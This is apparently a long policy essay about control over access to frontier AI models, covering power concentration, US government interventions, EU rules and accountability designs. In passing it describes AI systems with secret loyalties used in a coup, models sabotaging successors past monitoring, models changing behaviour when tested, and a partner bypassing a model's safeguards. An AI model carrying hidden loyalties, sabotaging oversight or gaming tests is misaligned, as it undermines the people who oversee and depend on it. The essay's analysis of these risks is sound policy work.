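Research was not necessarily going three times faster, since OpenAI expects bottlenecks to make overall progress lag behind such figures. If agents made half of a project ten times faster and left the other half unchanged, the project would still take 55% as long (0.5 + 0.5/10). The agents are also unreliable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) says OpenAI reported in November that they completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained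 models. So there is decent evidence that a private model speeds up its developer's work, but not of how much it speeds up development of the next model.

A developer that speeds up extends its lead only if its rivals speed up less. Suppose it starts six months ahead and its unreleased model makes it 50% faster, so that in a year it makes as much progress as it used to make in 18 months. If its rivals don't speed up, its lead doubles to a year. If public models make them 40% faster, its lead grows only to about seven months. If copying makes them twice as fast, they catch up by the end of the year.

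So far rivals have kept up fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general ability. Cloutier and colleagues found in August that two of them, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the leading closed models. But these comparisons leave out models that only their developers can test. Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, guessed that the public typically hears of a new ability three to nine months after it first exists. If that is still about right, open-weight models are roughly 7 to 13 months behind what the leading developers have in-house.

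### From useful to necessary

Even large competitors buy from the leaders. Meta develops its own models but reportedly still spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. Most businesses, however, adopt AI slowly. Sam Altman expected much faster disruption after GPT-4 appeared in 2023. SiliconANGLE reports that he told an interviewer in August that he had underestimated how long companies need to change their software, data access and compliance procedures. These delays slow the growth of dependence, but a company that has made all these changes for one supplier will also be slow to leave it.

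In the 1970s, the social critic Ivan Illich described an extreme form of dependence, which Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* applies to the AI debate. Once people have cars, cities spread out until walking is no longer practical, and then everyone needs a car. A government can break up an ordinary monopoly, but it can't easily make such a city walkable again. Similarly, if hospitals stop training people to test software because a model does it better, splitting up the model's developer in court won't bring the testers back.

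A government buying AI for its armed forces would also struggle to vet a supplier with a very large lead, according to Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. She told 80,000 Hours that only the supplier's own AI would be capable enough to do the vetting, and that it might be biased. No developer seems to be in that position yet. When the US government took Anthropic's newest models out of use for some weeks in June, many security experts said other models could do similar work.

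### Too important to regulate

Regulators depend on developers for much of what they know. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting that, although Anthropic's safety documents run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". This dependence already weakens regulation, but it is far from putting a company beyond regulators' control.

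AI companies' wealth could concentrate power further. Hadshar compares AI with oil, because states that live mainly on oil need little from their citizens and often give them little say. She puts oil's share of state revenue at roughly 30% in Norway (a stable democracy), 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong, or because 30% is too small a share to undermine democracy. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government might hesitate to restrain them and care less about everyone else. This is conjecture, since no company today earns even 1% of the world's income and governments still overrule AI developers.

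### How power could become extreme

Hadshar describes the wider danger in *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. By extreme concentration she means that a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. She argues that large projects have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Anyone planning something monstrous has therefore had to persuade many people to help or at least not to object, and AI workers could remove that check.

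Replacing employees with AI systems would also give a company's leaders more power inside it. Employees who think their employer is reckless can resign and say so in public, as two did this autumn. If AI systems did their jobs, the few people left in charge would no longer have to worry about such resignations.

Hadshar describes three routes, which she thinks are most dangerous in combination:

- **Power grabs.** A small group uses AI to seize control of a government or another institution.
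- **Economic change.** Wages fall as AI replaces workers, while the owners of AI become rich enough to influence governments or bypass them.
- **Weakened public understanding.** Events move too fast to follow, powerful people mislead the public, or only they have AI good enough to make sense of what is happening.

Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the first route and identifies three things that would make a coup easier: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to abilities such as planning, weapons design and hacking. A chief executive might, for example, have a model trained to serve him while appearing to serve everyone, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. If the company later supplied AI to an army, he could command its machines.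 He might not need many of them, because past coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions when the remaining troops believed that the plotters had already won.

Armies usually buy technology slowly, which might leave time to spot such a plot. Hadshar finds this less reassuring than it sounds, because an army with little practice in vetting AI might have to adopt it quickly if a rival does.

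Restricted access most directly affects exclusive abilities and public understanding. For example, a court might have to decide whether a merger between two AI companies is lawful. If the companies analyse the case with their best internal model while the judges and journalists have only last year's, the companies could understand the case far better than the people meant to check them, even if nobody lies.

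Hadshar doesn't claim that any of this is inevitable. She said that if AI stopped improving now, she would expect only moderate concentration, with historical precedent. Almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful today, so it should meet plenty of resistance. Competition could also keep good models cheap and widely available. Her argument depends on AI eventually replacing most human labour, and experts differ widely on when that will happen. In one survey, AI researchers gave even odds that AI could do every human task by 2047, but they gave the same odds for AI being able to take over every occupation only by 2116.

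### Fewer people to notice a mistake

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worries about a company building artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He predicts that company leaders will hide it for months, because they fear rivals and a public backlash, while using it to automate their own research. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the system was safe. A similarly small group of company leaders and US government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

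A dangerous flaw in a model is more likely to be noticed when more people examine it. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of noticing the flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 45% with 30 people (1 − 0.98³⁰) and more than 99% with 300. Colleagues who share the same training and bosses would do worse than independent examiners, which is another reason to let in outsiders.

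Misuse is also easier to hide in a small group. Kokotajlo lists requests that such a company might get to use its AI, such as to help its lawyers defeat lawsuits or help its security team work out which employees are leaking. A leader afraid of being prosecuted for earlier recklessness might ask the AI how to stay in power. Even people who began with good motives would be tempted to misuse it.

He uses the Manhattan Project to warn about secrecy. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but Soviet spies found out anyway. He expects China to learn about American AI projects in the same way.

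Kokotajlo once thought openness would make the race between developers worse, and the best protection against bad people with AGI was for good people to build it first. He has changed his mind on both points because he thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can. He now wants developers to keep the weights closed but let the public see what the models can do. They would publish the test scores of their best internal models, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access, and explain publicly why they think their work is safe.

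Kokotajlo concedes that the same tiny group would still make the decisions. One commenter on his essay argues that openness would not disperse power at all, because whoever chooses a superintelligent AI's goals has the power. If a developer tried to let the public choose them, the commenter argues, the government would probably step in and choose them itself. This is a serious objection to openness as a complete solution, but Kokotajlo's proposal would still help outsiders find flaws and expose abuses, which they can do without any say over the AI's goals.

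Amodei has proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a new model to help build a better one. Patel wants a stronger rule that would also require the public to have had access to the model for at least 90 days by then. He argues that if a company can't trust its monitoring to catch a model helping with a bioweapon, it shouldn't trust that monitoring to catch the model sabotaging its successor. An Anthropic spokesperson made a related point to Mills, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

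Patel is right about monitoring, but he treats anything too dangerous for the public as too dangerous for the developer, which isn't always true. A chemistry laboratory can safely keep substances that a supermarket shouldn't sell, because its staff are trained and few of them would misuse the substances. Similarly, a model that obeys everyone perfectly would be dangerous in public but might be fairly safe among vetted researchers.

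### The case for spreading access

Jeremy Howard argued against concentrating access well before any developer had restricted a model like Mythos Preview. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to proposals that governments license the development of frontier models. Howard reasoned that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, whether it is an AI model, a pen or a computer. He concluded that the only way to prevent misuse is to confine people to a narrow service while a few insiders keep the full model. Because insiders can study its weights and retrain it, he argued, they build better models faster than anyone else, and their advantage compounds.

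Howard added that people who were shut out would try to get access through theft, bribery or jobs at the companies that had it. Full access would then be limited to those who could afford to train a model or were willing to steal one. He preferred to regulate dangerous uses and to give the many people who want to protect society the same tools as the few who want to attack it.

Two parts of his case are weaker now. He thought any large company could train its own model for about $100 million, but a new frontier model now costs billions. The higher cost weakens his claim that control is futile but strengthens his worry about concentration. He also wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself, because models do nothing until someone uses them. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were mostly copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so rules that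 covered only products would not have applied to them.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, makes a more moderate case in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but objects to a "permissioned frontier", where researchers who want to work on the best models increasingly need permission from a handful of companies. He cites Anthropic's hidden limit on AI research in Fable 5, and says the real problem was that the company assumed it had the right to make that decision.

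Konwinski argues that safety comes from correcting errors, as in medicine and aviation, where people can openly challenge each other's assumptions. He proposes a research commons, supported by public and philanthropic money and help from companies, that would give scientists from many institutions computing power and access to state-of-the-art models. He admits it could not match the largest developers' budgets, but hopes that having less money would push researchers towards ideas those companies overlook.

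### How dispersal can go wrong

Wide access also gives powerful AI to the few people who want to kill. Suppose one user in a million would use a model to attempt a massacre. A group of 100 million users would include about 100 such people, while a group of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any, even if the developer's vetting achieved nothing.

Howard answers that the other users would be working on defence. This is more convincing for software than for biology. A company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, and an epidemic may spread widely in that time.

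Decentralised institutions can fail in their own ways. The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships and seminars on AI and philosophy, criticises proposals to replace the big developers with small models that communities own and run, because it is often unclear who belongs to the community, and the people who attend meetings tend to be activists and professionals rather than a fair sample. Someone still has to pay for the computers, set common standards and settle disputes. Small models may also miss benefits that need scale, such as those of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

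Konwinski's commons avoids some of these problems because he wants it to be large and to work with companies. But its managers would have to keep dangerous models secure and choose which researchers to admit, so they would be guarding access too. Still, a researcher whom Anthropic refused would have somewhere else to apply.

The Cosmos Institute prefers power that answers to several authorities at once. It draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people share fisheries, forests and water. In eastern Spain, local associations of farmers divide the water in each canal, and a tribunal in Valencia has settled disputes between them for at least five centuries. In AI, doctors' professional bodies could refuse to approve unsafe tools, and insurers could charge more for using them. One reader objected that taxi drivers might call a technology unsafe just to save their jobs.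 The institute admits that, even with such checks, a few companies would still build the best models.

### Comparing the two dangers

| | Concentrated access | Dispersed access |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone reverse it? | Yes, while it is only a restriction; perhaps not, once power is entrenched | Not if the weights are public; largely, if people use the developer's servers |
| How fast does the harm come? | Probably over years, though a coup could be sudden | Possibly within days of a release |
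| Who can correct the mistake? | At first the developer, rivals, courts and governments; later perhaps only those in power | Many defenders, but none of them can recall the weights |

For a single decision about a very dangerous model, this comparison favours restriction, because the developer can lift the restriction later. That advantage shrinks with each restriction that adds to the developer's lead. A hospital can't lift a restriction itself, so it can escape a mistaken restriction only while someone else can offer a substitute or make the developer change its mind.

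The damage from concentration is also easier to miss. A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid makes the news the same day, but a government can gradually become unable to manage without one company. By the time people notice, the company may be helping to write the rules meant to control it.

In most cases, developers can reduce both dangers by keeping the weights closed while letting many outsiders test the model, as Kokotajlo suggests. This is less useful for models so dangerous that even monitored access could help an attacker, and those are the models that would give an unchecked developer the most power.

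### Warning signs

The earliest sign that guarding access is becoming a concentration of power is a widening gap between internal and public models. A few months' delay for testing is normal, so the trend over several generations matters more than any one gap. On September 8, shortly after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced a mathematical result from a model that it called significantly more capable. The announcement shows that a gap exists but not that it is growing. To track the gap, outsiders would need the company to run the same tests on its internal and public models and publish each internal model's scores when it starts using that model.

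Another sign is a restriction with no end date and no condition for lifting it. Anthropic gave no end date for its restriction on Mythos Preview, but most of the restriction ended after only nine weeks. A developer that keeps a model restricted after open-weight models have caught up should have to give a new reason.

Refusals that have little to do with the stated danger can be a sign that a developer is using its control over access to gain power. If a developer restricts a model to prevent cyberattacks, it has grounds to refuse a hospital with weak logins, but that reason doesn't justify refusing a well-secured newspaper that has criticised the company or a careful laboratory that competes with it. One odd refusal may be a clerical error, so outsiders should compare how the developer treats similar applicants.

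Trading access for political favour would be the most serious sign and the hardest to see. A developer might give a ruling party's allies an early model in return for a contract or a weaker law, and both sides would have good reason to describe the deal as a matter of national security. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of a secret project to bring in the president for a similar reason, since a president who is part of the project will treat a whistleblower as a traitor. Anthropic's known discussions with the US government about access do not show such a trade, and its quarrel with the Pentagon is evidence against one. But the company declined to name the roughly 150 organisations it admitted in June, so outsiders cannot check whether it admitted any of them only for their political connections.

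## Would governments be better guardians?

If a developer used its control over access to punish a critic or shut out a rival, a government would be the obvious body to stop it. Many people therefore want governments to control access to dangerous models in the first place.

### The case for public control

Voters choose an elected government and can replace it, so it has a better claim than any company to settle moral questions, such as how many cyberattacks to risk for faster medical research. Courts can overturn its decisions. A government can also bind every developer in its territory, including those that would never restrict anything voluntarily.

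The last point matters because the most optimistic developer otherwise decides for everyone. In the five-developer example, the chance that at least one would mistakenly release a dangerous model was 41%. Suppose a regulator also has to approve each release and wrongly approves a dangerous model 10% of the time, independently of the developers. A mistaken release then requires both errors, so the chance falls to about 4% (10% of 41%).

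But a regulator's power normally ends at the border. If it can bind only three of the five developers, the chance of a mistaken release is still about 21%, because either of the other two can release the model anyway. A regulator will also sometimes block a safe model by mistake, and customers then can't turn to a rival in the same country.

### Developers who ask for regulation

Developers themselves have called for public control. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that society should decide how to manage frontier risks "through representative government, not by private companies acting alone".

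On June 10, 2026, Dario Amodei made a more detailed proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which American regulators can keep on the ground until they are safe. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo independent tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could run the tests itself or authorise private organisations to run them. It could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of those areas, or reverse its release.

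Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency laws, which would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed the worst ones. He thinks Mythos Preview resolved that uncertainty. He still concedes that regulators often lack the information they need, and that a fixed list of requirements can take up nearly all of a company's effort while the real danger lies elsewhere.

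Amodei worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He argues that the power to block models should come with protection against political favouritism, and that anyone facing legal action by the government should have access to AI as capable as the government's own. Such access would reduce the danger that the best-equipped side in a dispute understands the case far better than everyone else.

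Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Amodei of proposing strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, since an established company can pay for compulsory tests more easily than a new rival can. But the rules would also apply to Anthropic, and few companies volunteer to let a government withdraw their main product. Two days after the essay appeared, the government withdrew Anthropic's, though not by the process Amodei had proposed.

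### The American interventions of June 2026

President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. The order has the director of the National Security Agency use a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and to work with the government to select those partners.

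The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence. It also tells the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Small hospitals had no such advocate when Anthropic was choosing its first partners. But the order, as is standard for executive orders, gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a hospital that still got nothing could not sue under it.

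On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government used export-control law, which lets it require a licence by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation.

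The two sides gave different accounts of the reason. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports the government's version as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. In his account, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

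Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as narrow. The company said it had seen the technique reveal only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details of the government's concern. It repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

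Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the government has not published its evidence. The legal basis was also uncertain. Export law has traditionally covered goods and information that leave the country, whereas a foreigner who uses Fable 5 sends requests to a server and never receives the weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the government's authority plausible. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. An essay for Harvard Law Review also questioned the government's authority.

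Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Both models were back the next day. The deal ended the dispute without settling whether the government had the authority it claimed.

OpenAI received no such order, but when it announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, it limited the first release to a few partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on July 8, and the public got the model the next day. The 13-day delay was short and may have given defenders a small head start, but OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after the government took a rival's best models off the market.

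### Is it a licence?

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in the legal publication Lawfare that the United States now effectively licenses frontier models (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026). He had set out the reasoning in August, in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government sets the standard a model has to meet, influences who gets it early and decides when everyone else may have it. Conner thinks these steps together amount to a licence, though none does alone, because companies have seen what can happen to one that refuses.

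On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. If that conclusion is correct, the licence has no legal basis. Just Security points out that a compulsory system would need statutory authority, and that the order cites no statute.

A defender of the administration could answer that OpenAI agreed to a request, as any company is free to do. This would be more convincing if Anthropic had faced no consequences for refusing. Still, the criticism rests mainly on two cases from one month, both before the government had finished its framework. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the system has become more or less voluntary since then, because the framework is secret.

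The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On October 30, the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Twenty-eight were messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access. The government argued mainly that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that the names came from confidential customer lists. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government withheld the documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

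Some of this secrecy is sensible. Publishing the hacking tests could help developers train models to pass them, and publishing a list of partners could show attackers whom to target. Anthropic gave a similar reason for confidentiality in Project Glasswing. But secrecy about the rules themselves is harder to justify. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* suggests that officials keep the tests classified but publish a threshold of computing power or ability, so that developers at least know whether the process covers them.

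According to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026), officials reportedly told companies that the framework would exclude models anyone can download. This leaked detail raises further doubts because those are the only models that nobody can withdraw after a mistake.

Secrecy also means that voters would have no way to find out if the government favoured its friends. The Center for American Progress imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, and Conner accepts that another administration might have acted against the Mythos models, and with good reason.

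Independent testers inside the government could provide some protection. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This makes it easier for politicians to ask for a result to be changed, though it doesn't prove that anyone has changed one.

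American voters can remove a president, so the government is not a guardian in Dahl's sense. But they can't hold it to account for decisions they never hear about, and on those decisions they are not much better off than a hospital that Anthropic turned away in April. They do have the advantage that freedom-of-information law applies to the government but not to Anthropic. Protect Democracy could sue for the government's records, and a judge may yet order their release.

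### When a developer refuses the government

In the Pentagon dispute, an elected government wanted more access and the developer restricted it, which reverses their usual positions. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which in effect barred defence contractors from using the company's technology, as Al Habtoor Research Centre explains.

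The government has a serious democratic argument for its position. Voters elect officials, not Anthropic, to decide how to defend the country. A supplier that can change how a weapon behaves, or switch it off, could overrule a general in the middle of a war. If every supplier attached its own moral conditions, the armed forces would have to follow all of them when they fight.

Amodei answers that automation removes a check on governments. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order to fire on their fellow citizens, but a drone army might carry it out. Current law also lets the government buy data about Americans from private companies, and AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of each person's life. Amodei accepts autonomous weapons for defence against foreign enemies but wants to ban their use at home. On this view, Anthropic was maintaining a limit that the law should already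 have set.

The tests for distinguishing an ordinary refusal from an exercise of public power mostly favour Anthropic here. The government had a substitute in OpenAI, which signed a contract for classified work the day after the dispute with Anthropic reached a crisis. A company that declines a job someone else will do isn't controlling defence policy. If Anthropic had owned the only capable model, its conditions would have been much closer to a private veto, and the government's argument would be much stronger.

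The Pentagon's penalty against Anthropic is harder to defend than its disagreement with the company. It could simply have bought from OpenAI, but the designation also affected companies that wanted to keep using Claude. When export controls hit Anthropic in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved him right to have thrown the company out of the Pentagon. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. Neither fact proves that the June order was revenge, but a government that wanted to be seen as neutral would have avoided both.

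Courts have ruled both for and against Anthropic. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

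The rulings concern different laws, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they describe the government's conduct very differently. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November. Both sides had to explain themselves to judges, whereas none of the organisations that Anthropic refused in April had such a hearing.

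### Nuclear weapons and democracy

Some people would go further than regulation and have the state own the most dangerous models. The United States tried this with nuclear technology in 1946, when Congress gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's nuclear materials and the factories that made them. Companies could not sell nuclear bombs or choose who got them. Congress also set up a committee of its own members to supervise the commission.

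Dahl considered the result in a 1953 essay, *Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process*. He argued that decisions about atomic energy hardly fitted the democratic model, because secrecy and technical difficulty left them to a very small group. Most citizens, and most of their representatives, knew too little to take part. In his 1985 lecture, he asked whether such experts knew enough to rule. The earlier essay raises the problem that the public may own a technology without controlling it.

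Britain is an even clearer example. Prime Minister Clement Attlee and a handful of ministers decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb, without telling the full cabinet. Parliament learned of it 16 months later, from a brief answer to a member's question. Attlee had won a landslide election, but voters had not been asked about a bomb and couldn't object to a decision they didn't know about.

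Although the public knows that nuclear weapons exist, an American president can still order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that this is incompatible with democracy, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and a president could kill millions of people before Congress had met. A country under attack may have only minutes to respond, which is a good reason to let the president retaliate alone, but it doesn't justify letting the president strike first without anyone's agreement.

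The nuclear record is evidence against secret control by anyone, but few people would conclude from it that private companies should have controlled the bomb. Most decisions about access to AI also allow more time than a missile attack does. A government might need to act within hours when someone finds a way around a model's safeguards, but it can explain itself to a court the following week. Secrecy also does more harm with AI, which has civilian uses that warheads lack. Thousands of hospitals, for example, could use a model that finds flaws in their software.

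### The European Union's published rules

The European Union has chosen a more open form of public control. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026).

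The Commission's powers come from the AI Act, a law that elected representatives debated for three years and that anyone can read. A developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, and the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission, though only with two-thirds of the votes. The Commission therefore has delegated authority in a fairly full sense. An American developer told to withdraw a model in Europe would know which article of the Act it had broken. Anthropic had no comparable information about its safeguards on June 12.

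| | US action in June 2026 | EU powers since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Are the rules public? | The order is, but not the later framework | Yes |
| Does a developer need approval before release? | Officially no, in practice perhaps | No |
| How fast can officials act? | Within hours | Probably weeks or months |
| Can they make a developer supply someone? | They have not done so | The AI Act gives them no general power to |

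The European system is largely untested. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December over the hacking incidents in their tests, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on December 4. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research and so doesn't cover such tests. If they are right, Europe can inspect the models a company sells but not the more dangerous ones it keeps for itself. An open process is also slow. A regulator that has to gather evidence and hear the company's side might not have finished by the time attackers start using a newly discovered weakness.

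### People who vote for neither

Most of the people these decisions affect live outside the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. A nurse in Nairobi has no vote over Anthropic or the American government. The June directive showed how little such people count in the decision. It explicitly singled out foreigners, and Americans lost access only because the company couldn't tell the two groups apart. The users the government allowed back onto Mythos 5 two weeks later were "U.S. organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure" (Mayer Brown, 2026).

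The episode alarmed foreign governments about relying on American AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a British defence think tank, describes decisions about access as moving quietly out of open politics and into national security. For a foreign hospital, dealing with a security agency could be worse than dealing with the developer. The agency's duty is to its own country, while Anthropic wants customers everywhere and admitted organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing.

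This doesn't mean that Americans owe everyone the model. A country may refuse to export missiles without wronging the foreigners who don't get them. But a model that finds software flaws is partly defensive, and the same software runs all over the world. If the US government lets American power companies repair their systems first, attackers have a reason to target Kenya's instead. Winning an American election gives a president a mandate to put Americans first, but it doesn't justify that priority to people in other countries.

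Large governments can bargain for themselves. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that, the day before Trump signed his order, the European Commission confirmed it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos. No developer wants to lose the EU's market, which gives the EU bargaining power that Kenya lacks.

Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against AI attacks and share the benefits, while each kept full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would try to draw in other countries by making it attractive to join and damaging to be left out. This would give many more voters some influence over access. But the founding members would decide which governments were democratic enough, and exclusion would harm people living under dictators they had not chosen.

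Some help can reach outsiders without anyone's permission. When maintainers fix a flaw in Linux, a hospital in Nairobi can install the fix on the same day as one in New York. But for help with its own programs, the Nairobi hospital depends on what foreign officials and companies decide to allow.

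## What would make a developer's control over access accountable?

No developer could consult everyone affected before restricting a dangerous model. But someone else could set the terms on which the developer controls access, check that it follows them, and have the power to end its control. The developer would then hold delegated authority, even if it still made most of the individual decisions.

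### Five conditions

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, divides accountability into three parts. Other people can observe what a decision-maker does, a competent body can make the decision-maker justify its actions, and that body can impose consequences if the justification fails. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies this account to AI.

For control over access, five conditions would put these parts into practice and make the power temporary:

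- An outside body sets the criteria. Otherwise an inspector can only confirm that the developer followed rules it wrote for itself.
- The developer gives a reason for each restriction and each refusal, specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. An outsider can check a claim that a hospital's staff share passwords, but not a claim about "security concerns".
- Someone independent checks those reasons, with access to the model and the test results. The developer can neither dismiss the checkers nor stop their pay.
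- Refused applicants can appeal to someone with the power to admit them.
- The power expires on a fixed date unless the outside body renews it. The developer then has to argue for continuing the restriction, and the hospital doesn't have to argue for ending it.

Anthropic's published criteria for security workers partly meet the second condition, but Anthropic wrote them and judges any reapplication itself.

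Some regulators already meet most of these conditions. Of six arrangements Rost examined, American regulation of medical devices that use AI had the strongest accountability. Manufacturers must submit evidence before they sell a device, advisory committees and Congress can ask questions in public, and the regulator can order a recall. The voluntary commitments of frontier developers were the weakest design of the six. These ratings are one person's judgement. Rost also warns that disclosure helps less when a model can detect a test and change its behaviour. This is a much more serious problem for checking whether a model is dangerous than for checking whether a hospital's staff share passwords.

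### The comparison with central banks

Central banks show how experts can act independently under a public mandate. The British government gives the Bank of England an inflation target of 2%, and a committee at the Bank sets interest rates without asking ministers. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in an open letter to the finance minister. Parliament can change the arrangement by law.

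Governments gave central banks this independence partly because politicians facing an election are tempted to cut interest rates to create a short boom and leave the inflation to their successors. A developer that is about to sell shares, or to lose customers to a rival, is similarly tempted to release a model too early. The argument for independent central banks therefore supports having someone other than the company decide when to release a model.

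The comparison with central banks fails in other ways. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so everyone can see when a central bank has missed its target, but nobody can count the attacks that a restriction prevented. A central bank also sets one interest rate for the whole economy, while a developer decides about applicants one at a time and can treat two similar hospitals differently. And central banks don't sell to the public or compete with the firms their decisions affect, whereas a developer may be denying access to a competitor.

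Bank supervisors are a closer match because they make decisions about individual firms. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the state or an industry levy funds these supervisors, and that their powers range from sending a warning letter to withdrawing a bank's licence. Those powers only help if supervisors use them. The Swiss supervisor worried about Credit Suisse for years and took many smaller steps, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

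Supervision can also begin before a law requires it. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house that examined its members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that did not pass. AI developers could similarly start with a contract.

### Anthropic's trust

Ben Bernanke became chair of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, after a president nominated him and the Senate confirmed him, and he had to testify regularly to Congress. In July 2026 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, where existing members, rather than elected officials, choose new ones.

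Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. A trust is meant to protect that purpose, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes its five trustees as having no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trustees elect four of Anthropic's seven directors and can renew their one-year terms without limit, and that one trustee seat was vacant when the company sold shares to the public in November. Shareholders elect the other three directors, but a single special share gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of that vote.

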